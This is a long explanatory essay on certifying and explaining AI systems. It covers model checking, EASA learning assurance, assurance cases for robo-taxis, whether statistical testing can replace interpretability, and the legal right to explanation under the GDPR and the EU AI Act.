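The main problem in certifying a neural network is tracing its behaviour to requirements, which a certifier could not do even if the network were deterministic. Engineers can make a trained network with fixed weights give the same output for the same image every time, although EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a European working group on AI standards, describes AI avionics as fundamentally non-deterministic. Such a network would satisfy the rule that critical software must be deterministic, which Lyons and colleagues find implied in aviation safety regulations.

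### Proving what a robot will choose

Developers can avoid part of this problem by using neural networks only for perception and leaving decisions to a component that people can read. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and colleagues have developed ways to prove properties of such a component when it consists of beliefs, goals and plans, as the delivery robot's does. They use a model checker, the kind of program that found the Care-O-bot's missed fridge alerts.

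A certifier might want proof that the delivery robot never drives onto the crossing while it believes that somebody is there. In logical notation, this is

□ (drive → ¬B somebody on crossing)

where □ means "at every moment on every path", → means "implies", ¬ means "not" and B means "the robot believes that".

The model checker does not need a camera because, before each step, it tries both the case where the robot believes somebody is on the crossing and the case where it believes nobody is. It runs the next step of the robot's program in each case, saves the resulting states, and continues until it finds no new ones. If it reaches a state that violates the property, it prints the path that led there.

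The property looks certain to hold, because the robot can choose the plan "Cross now" only if it believes the crossing is empty. But suppose that it checks this condition when it chooses the plan and starts to drive one step later. The model checker would then find this path:

1. The robot believes that the crossing is empty.
2. It chooses "Cross now".
3. It detects a cyclist on the crossing.
4. It drives.

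An ordinary test would reveal this fault only if a cyclist happened to arrive in the short interval between the choice and the action. After the developer adds a check immediately before driving, the model checker can examine every path again. If none violates the property, the developer has a proof that the property holds.

The proof covers only what the robot does with its beliefs. If its camera misses a cyclist, the robot can hit the cyclist without violating the property, so the certifier still needs evidence about the camera and the software that interprets its images. A robot that never moved would also satisfy the property, so the developer also has to prove that the robot eventually crosses if the road stays clear.

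Size is another limit, since twenty true-or-false beliefs already have more than a million combinations. The model may also differ from the real program, especially if somebody translated one into the other by hand. Fisher and Dennis's group reduced this risk with a tool that checks the agent's own program.

### Evidence about data and training

EASA proposes "learning assurance" for the network itself. The developer has to show, through planned and systematic steps, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model performs well enough on new data and in all foreseeable conditions.

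The developer of the runway system would first define its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work, such as certain distances, runways and kinds of weather. They would then collect and label images, check that the images represent the whole domain, and divide them into separate sets for training and testing. After training the network, they would estimate how well it performs on images it has not seen. Finally, they would transfer it to the aircraft's computer and verify it again.

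This creates a different kind of traceability, in which the certifier can follow the haze requirement to the hazy training images and to the test results in haze, but not to anything inside the network.

EASA also sets out which evidence a developer can reuse after a change. If an approved airport system moves to a different airport, the developer has to revisit data collection and labelling, and much of the training and testing. If only the computer that runs the network changes, EASA expects the developer to repeat the checks on the implementation but not to collect new data.

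EASA acknowledges that learning assurance may leave the inner design of complex models, particularly neural networks, insufficiently transparent. It also limits where developers may use such models, because there is still little operational experience with its guidance and some ways of meeting the most demanding objectives are not yet available. For now, it will not accept models trained on labelled examples at the two highest assurance levels, A and B, which include systems whose failure could destroy an aircraft. It will accept models that learn from unlabelled data only at level D, where a failure would have minor effects.

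The earliest uses are likely to be modest. Dubois reports in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first might be systems that alert pilots when the aircraft may run off the end of the runway, followed by systems that detect other air traffic.

### An assurance case for one hazard

A certifier needs some way to combine proofs, test results and training records. One way is an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's offshore industry formally adopted such cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022, *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*). The car industry's standard ISO 26262 also requires them, and Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a similar claims-based process for AI in the US military.

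Porter and colleagues imagine a robo-taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. One hazard would be that a taxi hits a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk at night.

Suppose that the taxis drive at no more than 30 miles per hour, or about 13.4 metres per second. With the braking limits that Uber used, a taxi would need about 22 metres to stop. If the software takes half a second to react, the taxi travels almost 7 metres more before it starts to brake. The developer therefore has to show that it can recognise the danger from about 30 metres away. In outline, the case might look like this:

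| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The taxi stops in time for a person who crosses away from a crosswalk at night |
| Context | Lit streets in the service area, dry roads, at most 30 miles per hour |
| Argument | The taxi stops in time if it detects the person from 30 metres away, predicts that they will enter its lane, and brakes within half a second |
| Evidence on detection | Results of night tests with people in dark clothing, in wheelchairs and pushing bicycles |
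| Evidence on prediction | Comparison of predicted and actual paths, including cases in which the software changes its mind about what the object is |
| Evidence on braking | Measurements on a test track, and a proof that the software never delays braking once it predicts a collision |

Uber's software would have failed on two of these points. Its predictions were unreliable whenever it reclassified an object, and the evidence has to cover exactly that case. Its one-second wait before braking would add more than 13 metres to the taxi's stopping distance at 30 miles per hour, which would invalidate the argument.

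Certifiers can look for such gaps because the developer sets out the reasoning openly in the case. Porter and colleagues use a notation from the University of York to divide the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on a piece of evidence. The conclusion always remains open to challenge. For example, if a taxi failed to detect somebody with an umbrella, the developer would have to revise the case.

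A well-organised case can still omit a hazard. Marko and colleagues argue that developers must decide which conditions are relevant, but that any choice they make is bound to be wrong because anything physically possible can happen on a road. A software update that corrects one fault may also disturb functions that the developer has already shown to be safe, so the vehicle may need a new certificate, which can be expensive.

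Who examines the assurance case also matters. Marko and colleagues note that carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, while a third party approves them in the European Union. An American manufacturer could therefore write an excellent assurance case and sell the car without any outsider reading it first.

### What EASA wants developers to explain

EASA's concept paper defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. This definition is broader than the one in IEEE's draft standard, which concerns only non-experts. EASA sets one group of objectives for developers, certifiers and investigators, and another for end users such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

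According to the expert group, the developer has to list who needs explanations and why. These explanations should at least clarify how outputs depend on inputs, help detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviour. The developer must then document methods that meet these needs by explaining either the whole model or single outputs.

EASA refers developers to *CoDANN II*, its joint report with Daedalean, which has a chapter on explanation methods. These include local approximations, like those LIME makes, and saliency maps, some of which failed the tests with randomised networks. EASA calls its examples illustrative and expects better techniques to emerge. Until then, certifiers would be wise to ask for evidence that an explanation method is faithful before they accept its results.

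Other objectives do not require anyone to understand the network. The system has to give a confidence level for its outputs and monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions for which the developer has guaranteed its performance. The runway system, for example, should detect fog thicker than it was designed for. The system must also supply data to a recorder so that investigators can reconstruct its inputs and outputs in order. On an aircraft, the recorder's memory has to survive a crash.

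EASA treats learning assurance as a precondition for explainability because it considers explainability impractical without confidence in the system's performance. That order seems sensible, since a faithful explanation of an unreliable network may help the developer repair it but gives a certifier no reason to approve it.

### What pilots and controllers should be told

For each output that matters to a pilot or controller's task, the developer has to decide whether an explanation is necessary. Any explanation should be clear and help the user judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. It might include the goal of an action, the factors the system used and the source of its data.

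The timing of explanations is just as important. EASA wants the crew to know before the system lowers the landing gear, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency there may be no time to read an explanation, so the system can provide it afterwards. Users should also be able to ask for more detail. EASA counts what pilots learn in training as "latent" explainability, since it helps them work out for themselves why the system did something.

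EASA recognises that a good explanation can reduce trust, for instance when it warns of a malfunction. It also suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detail than those who distrust it. That advice is more doubtful, because explanations have often failed to stop people from accepting a system's wrong recommendations, and a pilot who trusts the system too much may most need a reason to check it.

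These requirements depend on how the system and the user share the work. EASA requires no special explanations for Level 1A systems, which improve the information people already use. Explanations become necessary when the system recommends decisions (Level 1B) or carries them out under supervision (Level 2). At Level 3B, the system flies without any human involvement, so there is no end user who needs an explanation. Developers, certifiers and investigators will still need explanations, and EASA expects its objectives for those explanations to apply at every level.

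### From guidance to rules

The concept paper is not binding. On 10 November 2025, EASA took a step towards formal rules by publishing a proposal, NPA 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reports that the public had three months to comment and that the proposal prepares for rules on AI assistance and on teams of people and AI. According to EASA, the proposal contains detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act.

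The proposal makes explainability one element of a wider framework. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the other elements include technical robustness, risk mitigation and human oversight, and EASA would classify systems by how much authority they have, then adjust the assurance requirements to each system's effect on safety. A further proposal will connect this general framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, but its list of recent work for a conference that September included only the first proposal.

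In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the concept paper's third issue for comment. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, where the responsible person may be far away or absent, and to systems that learn by trial and error.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls for introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is low, and for using industry standards. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. The distinction matters to a certifier because a system that keeps learning may change after the certifier has examined it.

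The main industry standard for AI in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is still unfinished. SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, formed a joint committee in 2019. The committee began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which explains why developers cannot rely on existing standards for AI. It then started work on the new standard. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* describes the development process at the core of that standard.

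In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE is now targeting 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. Supporting information and examples are due in mid-2027. Until the standard is published, developers have no finished counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning.

### Do certifiers examine the machine or the process?

Porter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transparency. Machine transparency concerns what happens inside a system and why it produces its outputs. Assurance transparency concerns the decisions people make while developing, testing and using the system. If a fleet of robo-taxis repeatedly failed to hand over control in certain places, machine transparency might reveal which inputs led to the failures. With assurance transparency, an auditor could find out why the developers had left those places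 out of the training data.

Certifiers of conventional software can see both how it was developed and how it makes decisions, because the development records lead to code that they can read. The developer of a neural network can have complete records of the data, training and tests and still be unable to explain any of the network's decisions.

In practice, certifiers mainly require assurance transparency. EASA (2026) advises aviation authorities to ask developers how they selected and labelled their data, how they verified the model, and what documents, test results and audit access the authority will need. It describes transparency as the information people need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, a description that does not mention the causes of a particular decision. EASA also suggests that a software tool may not need separate approval if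 someone fully and independently checks all its output.

How much transparency a certifier needs depends partly on what counts as transparency. Porter and colleagues include audits of datasets and descriptions of a system's architecture, and certifiers want to see both. Certifiers demand much less insight into how a network reaches individual decisions, probably because developers often cannot provide it. For now, EASA also keeps neural networks out of the most critical functions.

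Records of the process can still miss a serious fault. The developers of the program that recognised horses by a photographer's tag could have documented every photograph, label and test result, and the records would have shown nothing wrong. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn of the same danger in medicine, where a program that seemed to detect COVID-19 in X-rays relied on irrelevant features of the images. A certifier might catch such a fault by asking whether the data came from enough different sources. Otherwise, somebody has to find out which features of the images the program relies on.

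## Could thorough testing take the place of understanding?

A certifier who tested the COVID-19 program on X-rays from enough other hospitals would probably have noticed that it failed there, without learning which image features it relied on. Several philosophers think that people should judge AI systems mainly by how often they are right, and that a general demand for explanations can do harm.

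### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anybody knew how it worked, and psychiatrists are still not certain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations, however, have badly misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred a very extensive operation for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed this was false.

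The philosopher Alex John London used this feature of medicine to defend opaque AI. According to Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, London argued that where people know little about the underlying causes, they should not put explainability ahead of accuracy, because patients would pay for it with missed diagnoses and needless tests. Suppose an opaque program finds 95% of cancers and a readable one finds 92%. Among 10,000 patients with cancer, a hospital that chose the readable program would miss 300 more. (Rudin denies that developers usually face this choice with structured data, but with medical images they often do.)

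Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people often want it only as a means to another end, such as preventing discrimination. A bank can check for discrimination by comparing how often its program refuses different groups, without looking inside the program. Explaining how a network works may also fail to justify its decisions. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's comparison with a person who, asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

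Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that explanations should be required for particular decisions, whoever makes them, and not for AI as such. A parent expects a child to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. Robbins describes a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. A rule that all AI must explain its decisions would ban it. Robbins thinks this program cannot cause harm, but concedes in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the program reports one.

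Robbins argues that developers don't need machine learning for decisions that do need reasons. Somebody has to check whether the program's reasons are acceptable, so that person must already know which reasons are acceptable, and developers could write those into an ordinary program. This argument goes too far, because people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones or say how much each should count. For example, anyone can see that a photographer's tag is no evidence of a horse, even if they can't write rules for recognising horses.

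### Do people meet the standard themselves?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that people are opaque too. A judge can give reasons for a sentence but may have reached it by intuition and found the reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues worry that regulators hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. The researchers still want explanations, but of the kind people give each other, in terms of beliefs and aims rather than a system's internal architecture.

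In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people are opaque but argues that they are all opaque in much the same way. Human decision-making evolved slowly and varies little from person to person. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data, so they can fail in ways that no person would. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, which made cars slow down on the highway. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

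The driving test illustrates Hill's point. In testimony on driverless cars, the American research organisation RAND noted that a road test could show that a car has basic driving skills, but not how safe it is. A learner's test is just as short, but the examiner can assume that a person who stops for pedestrians will also stop for one in a carnival costume, because people share the ability to recognise each other. The examiner couldn't assume the same of a neural network. The double standard therefore seems justified as a demand for more evidence, but more testing might supply that evidence as well as an explanation would.

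### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in each of n independent trials. The probability that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it never does fail, p could still be above zero, and the 95% upper bound is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

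p ≈ 3/n

A robot that has delivered 300 parcels without dropping one might therefore still drop as many as one in 100.

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 0.0000000109) to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

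A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would have a 78% chance of being involved in at least one death in 275 million miles, and so of failing the test.

Showing that a car is safer than people takes far longer than showing that it is no worse, while injuries and crashes are common enough to give results much sooner:

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
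|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

If the car really is 20% safer, the figures in the second row give the developer an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even these figures are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known, but many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles as recently as 1994.

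### When the software or the streets change

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent, that the chance of failure stays constant, and that the trials resemble the conditions in which people will use the system. Somebody must notice every failure, which is easy when the failure is a death on the road but hard when a software agent submits a false tip.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman (2025) doubts that real fleets meet these conditions, because every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, according to *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026). At that rate, the company needs more than a year to cover 275 million miles. If it changed the software every four weeks and counted only the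 current version's miles, it would have about 16 million miles for each version. Driving that far without a death would rule out only death rates above 19 per 100 million miles, or 17 times the human rate.

Discarding all the test miles from earlier versions would be excessive, since a new version may differ only in how it displays a map. But to keep counting those miles, engineers need reason to believe that the change did not affect how the car drives. They might rerun the old tests or know which parts of the software depend on which, so in practice the mileage argument already relies on some understanding of the system.

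A change of conditions has a similar effect. Imagine a fleet that drives 300 million miles without a death, but only 1% of them in heavy rain. The overall upper bound is 1 death per 100 million miles. For heavy rain alone, it is 3 divided by 3 million, or 100 deaths per 100 million miles. The overall figure would be of very little use for predicting the death rate in a rainy city.

### Drawing conclusions about untested cases

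Engineers do not have to test a car's brakes at every speed, because they understand how the brakes stop the car. On a given surface, the braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so they can measure it at 30 and 60 miles per hour and calculate it for 45. MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes the AI researcher John Fox on this advantage in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013). Fox wrote that engineers in fields with strong design theories can predict how a system will fail before anyone builds it.

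Knowing how an AI system works can help in the same way. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. This was accurate, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. More tests at the same hospitals would have confirmed the prediction. But anyone who knew how the network handled asthma, and why, could foresee that a hospital using it to decide who needed intensive care would send home some of the patients most in need.

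The hospital should have tested the network for this new use, as defenders of testing can reply, but somebody must first realise that the new use is different enough to need another test. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote likewise sees much of the problem with opaque medical AI as a question of whether its results will carry over to new settings.

Knowing the mechanism does not always help, however. An explanation that LIME fits around one decision may be wrong about a very different input. Engineers who have every weight of a large network know its mechanism completely, yet they usually have to run it to find out what it will do in a new situation. A proof about a robot's program covers only the hazards that its developers thought to include, as Fox also warned. The surgeons who removed too much tissue believed in a mechanism that was wrong. Engineers should therefore treat an account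 of the mechanism as a prediction to test, especially if it comes from a post-hoc method.

### Is an AI system like a drug?

The comparison with medicine is strongest when the thing under test stays the same. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, and human bodies change very slowly, so a trial from decades ago can still be useful to doctors. A neural network with fixed weights that reads one type of scan at one hospital comes fairly close to this, but a driverless car that gets new software every few weeks does not.

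Even for drugs, trials are only part of the evidence. If 3,000 people take a new drug and none has a certain fatal reaction, the 3/n rule allows for a rate as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 deaths among the first million patients. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after approval, and can withdraw a drug that turns out to be dangerous. Anyone who cites drug trials to defend opaque AI should also support monitoring AI systems after release and withdrawing dangerous ones.

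In some ways software is easier to monitor and recall than a drug. A car can record what happened before a crash, and its maker can correct or switch off every vehicle remotely, while a drug company has to reach pharmacies and patients. But a bad update can put the same fault into every car on the same day, so the failures will not be independent.

A drug trial measures whether patients get better, but a test of an AI system often measures only whether the program is right, even though a person will make the final decision. Buijsman describes an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was right 86% of the time. They scored 53.9%, slightly below the 55.5% scored by people without help, because they usually kept to their own answer when the AI disagreed. In another study, professional recruiters made worse decisions with an AI that was 85%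 accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

Buijsman takes such results as a reason to want explanations, but acknowledges that current explanation methods have done little to improve people's decisions. The results seem to be at least as good a reason to want better tests. As in a drug trial, a hospital could compare doctors who have the AI with doctors who do not, and count how many patients each group diagnoses correctly. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still produced better results under such conditions, no argument based on outcomes could rule it out. The trial would also show whether doctors use the system at all. In *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate opaque one, and that designers have good reason to respect that preference.

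### Simulation, staged release and field data

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving alone, and recommended adding methods such as simulation and pilot studies. Engineers can simulate a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road thousands of times, with small variations, without endangering anyone. However, a simulator contains only what its designers put in, and Uber's engineers might have left out people who cross away from a crosswalk. Engineers therefore have to show that the simulator predicts what happens on real roads before they can count simulated miles towards the 275 million.

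In a staged release, a company starts with a few cars in a small area, perhaps with a person at the wheel, and expands if the results are good. Data on crashes and injuries accumulate early, so serious problems may show up while the fleet is still small. But the public is then part of the test. Kalra and Paddock thought some uncertainty before release was unavoidable and wanted regulators to plan for it, with scheduled safety reviews and requirements that change with the evidence.

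Ten years later, in June 2026, Waymo published an analysis of the more than 220 million driverless miles its cars had covered by the end of March. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, the cars were involved in 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer crashes that caused any reported injury, regardless of who was at fault. By late September, Waymo had reached 270 million miles and reported 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

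Alvarez reports 45 fewer serious crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 48. Luck cannot explain the gap, because with 3 crashes observed, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is about 8, a sixth of the human figure.

The choice of human benchmark could explain part of it. Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering one, for example by comparing driving in easy conditions with an average that includes hard ones. Waymo uses human crash rates on surface streets, which is fairer than a national average. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same places and years. Waymo had 68% fewer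 crashes serious enough to report to the police. That figure combines cities, however, and in Austin Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers.

The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in only 2.4 deaths over 220 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would not establish that the fleet is involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. The fleet also changed its software and expanded to new areas while it accumulated those miles.

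Still, these results considerably strengthen the case for testing. Waymo's cars have been much safer than human drivers by the measures that matter most to road users, although nobody can fully explain how their networks reach each decision. But most of this evidence was collected after the cars were on the road. Waymo calls its crash data retrospective validation and uses other methods to assess whether its software is ready for release.

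### Which uses favour testing and which favour understanding

Testing can largely take the place of understanding when failures are common enough to count, cause little harm and are discovered quickly. Robbins gives the example of a program that flags suspicious credit card payments. The customer confirms whether the payment was genuine, so the bank soon learns how often the program raises false alarms, and a mistake usually only annoys the customer.

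Robbins also includes a program that detects cancerous moles, since a false alarm leads only to a biopsy. But a missed cancer can kill, so this program needs stricter testing, with separate figures for misses and false alarms. It also needs separate figures for different groups of patients, because it performed poorly on dark skin. An explanation of a single diagnosis might not have revealed this problem because, according to Robbins, the program did not base its diagnoses on skin colour.

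Understanding matters more when nobody can observe the outcome. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its accuracy figures leave out the people its mistakes hurt most. A refused applicant also gains little from hearing how often the program is right. Buijsman argues that people cannot challenge the reasoning behind a decision without knowing that reasoning. Robbins would keep opaque machine learning out of such decisions, but Buijsman would allow it in a supporting role, as long as a person can explain the final decision without referring to it.

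Understanding also has an advantage over testing when disasters are rare, because a developer cannot wait for enough of them to estimate a rate. Developers of driverless cars need both. A company whose cars have driven 200 million miles safely in dry cities can reasonably put more cars on the same streets. Before its first winter in a snowy city, it has to test in snow, and its engineers will choose better tests if they know how snow affects the sensors and which parts of the software depend on those sensors.

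## How have these reasons been turned into duties to explain?

Engineers can investigate for themselves how snow affects a car's sensors, but a person whose loan application a program has rejected must rely on the lender's goodwill or on a law that makes the lender explain. Governments and their advisers have justified such laws partly with the arguments from trust, debugging and certification. They have also argued that people cannot contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

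### From honest robots to contestable decisions

In 2010, a group of experts convened by two British research councils wrote five principles of robotics. Under the fourth, designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". The principle is meant to prevent misplaced trust, for example when a child believes that a toy is fond of them. It does not require anyone to explain a robot's decisions.

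In *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee discussed the transparency of decisions as a separate issue, alongside verification and validation, and noted that AI systems could rarely give a reason for a decision. The committee thought it was too early for general regulation and recommended a standing commission to study the ethical and legal questions.

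In April 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which brought all these reasons together. According to the guidelines, transparency is crucial to users' trust. Records of data and decisions help people find out why a decision was wrong, prevent the same mistake and audit the system. People affected by a decision also need information, because without it the decision "cannot be duly contested". The group conceded that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output, and suggested relying on records and audits in those cases.

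The EU made some of this binding in the AI Act, adopted in 2024. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* begins its case for the law with trust: the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". Its main example, however, is about fairness. People often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so they may struggle to tell whether it unfairly disadvantaged someone who applied for a job or a public benefit. This example supports a duty to explain better than the appeal to trust does, because explanations often increase people's trust in a system whether or not the system deserves it.

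### Does the GDPR contain a right to an explanation?

Lawyers had already spent years arguing about an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone, such as the automatic refusal of credit. Where the law allows such decisions, the person can usually demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. Articles 13 to 15 entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". But the word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the introductory text, which helps courts interpret the law but does not itself create rights.

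Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, argued that the new law would in effect create such a right. They thought an explanation should at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction, so that people could ask which features mattered most, or whether a program was less likely to recommend a loan for a member of a minority.

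Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a particular decision after it is made. Companies have to give the information in Articles 13 and 14 when they collect the data, before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words, so Wachter et al. concluded that it too covered only the general workings. They also pointed out that legislators had considered including a right to an explanation in the binding text but left it out.

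Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, doubted that the two kinds of explanation were so separate. Someone who knows exactly how a system works and what data it used can often work out why it reached a particular decision. Selbst and Powles also argued that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

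### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on EU law, settled much of this dispute on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a customer, whom the court calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy.

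The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes CK's attempts to find out why. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its reasoning. The agency went to court, claiming that it would have to reveal a trade secret, but lost in October 2019. The agency had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", so she could not tell how it had calculated her score. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, even though it had provided nothing new.

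CK sued again, and an administrative court in Vienna found signs that the agency had given her false information. The agency had told her that her credit standing was very good, but the profile it actually used had led to the refusal. The court asked the CJEU what the agency had to disclose and whether CK was entitled to check it.

The agency had scored CK but had not refused her the contract. The CJEU had addressed this problem in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German agency SCHUFA that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies on it heavily. Without that ruling, the agency that scored CK could have said that it had decided nothing, and the phone operator could have said that it did not know how the score was produced.

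In CK's case, the CJEU found that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the person can see which of their data it used and how. This is close to what Selbst and Powles had proposed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right that Article 22 does not contain the right, but the court found it in Article 15, which it interpreted using recital 71. The right still applies only to decisions covered by Article 22, so it may not help if an employee of the phone company seriously considers the score before refusing a customer.

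The words "actually applied" also mean the explanation must be faithful. A letter that CK understood would still not meet the requirement if it described a calculation the agency had not used.

### Why handing over a formula is not enough

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The CJEU ruled that a company cannot meet its duty just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

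An invented example shows what is missing. Suppose that an agency calculates

score = 400 + 3 · age + 20 · years at current address − 80 · p

where p is 1 if many people in the applicant's postcode have unpaid debts and 0 otherwise. An applicant who is 30, has lived at the same address for two years and lives in such a postcode scores 400 + 90 + 40 − 80 = 450. The phone company requires 500.

This formula is simple, but the applicant may not know the required score, and a real formula could have hundreds of terms. It would be more useful to tell them that they would have scored 530 in a different postcode. They could then check whether the agency has the right address, or object that it judged them by their neighbours' debts.

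*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its judgment, suggests that a company could explain a decision by telling people how far different data would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed much the same in a 2018 paper on explaining decisions "without opening the black box". The method works even for a neural network that nobody can interpret, since the company only has to change the data and run the program again.

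A company still has some freedom to choose a convenient answer. The applicant in the example would also have passed, with 510 points, if they had lived at the same address for five years. An agency that mentioned only this would be telling the truth, but the applicant would not learn that they were refused the contract because of their postcode.

### How the court weighs trade secrets

A company that wants to withhold an explanation to protect what it considers a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exception.

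*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the judgment, welcomes this as a first step but notes that consumers still have no right to get the protected information directly. That seems a reasonable compromise, since an authority can check a formula that would mean little to most applicants. But the authority needs people who can check it, and the Vienna court had to appoint an expert. The procedure is also slow. The CJEU only interprets the law, so CK's case went back to Vienna for a decision more than five years after her first victory.

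### What the AI Act requires, and for whom

The GDPR protects people whose data a company uses. The AI Act also regulates the systems themselves, with its strictest rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, scoring exams and assessing credit. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, contains the main duties to provide information:

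| Article | What the law requires | Who receives the information | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Technical documentation, written before the system goes on the market | Authorities and approved assessment bodies | Certification |
| 12 | Automatic logs throughout the system's life | Provider and deployer, and authorities on request | Finding faults and risks |
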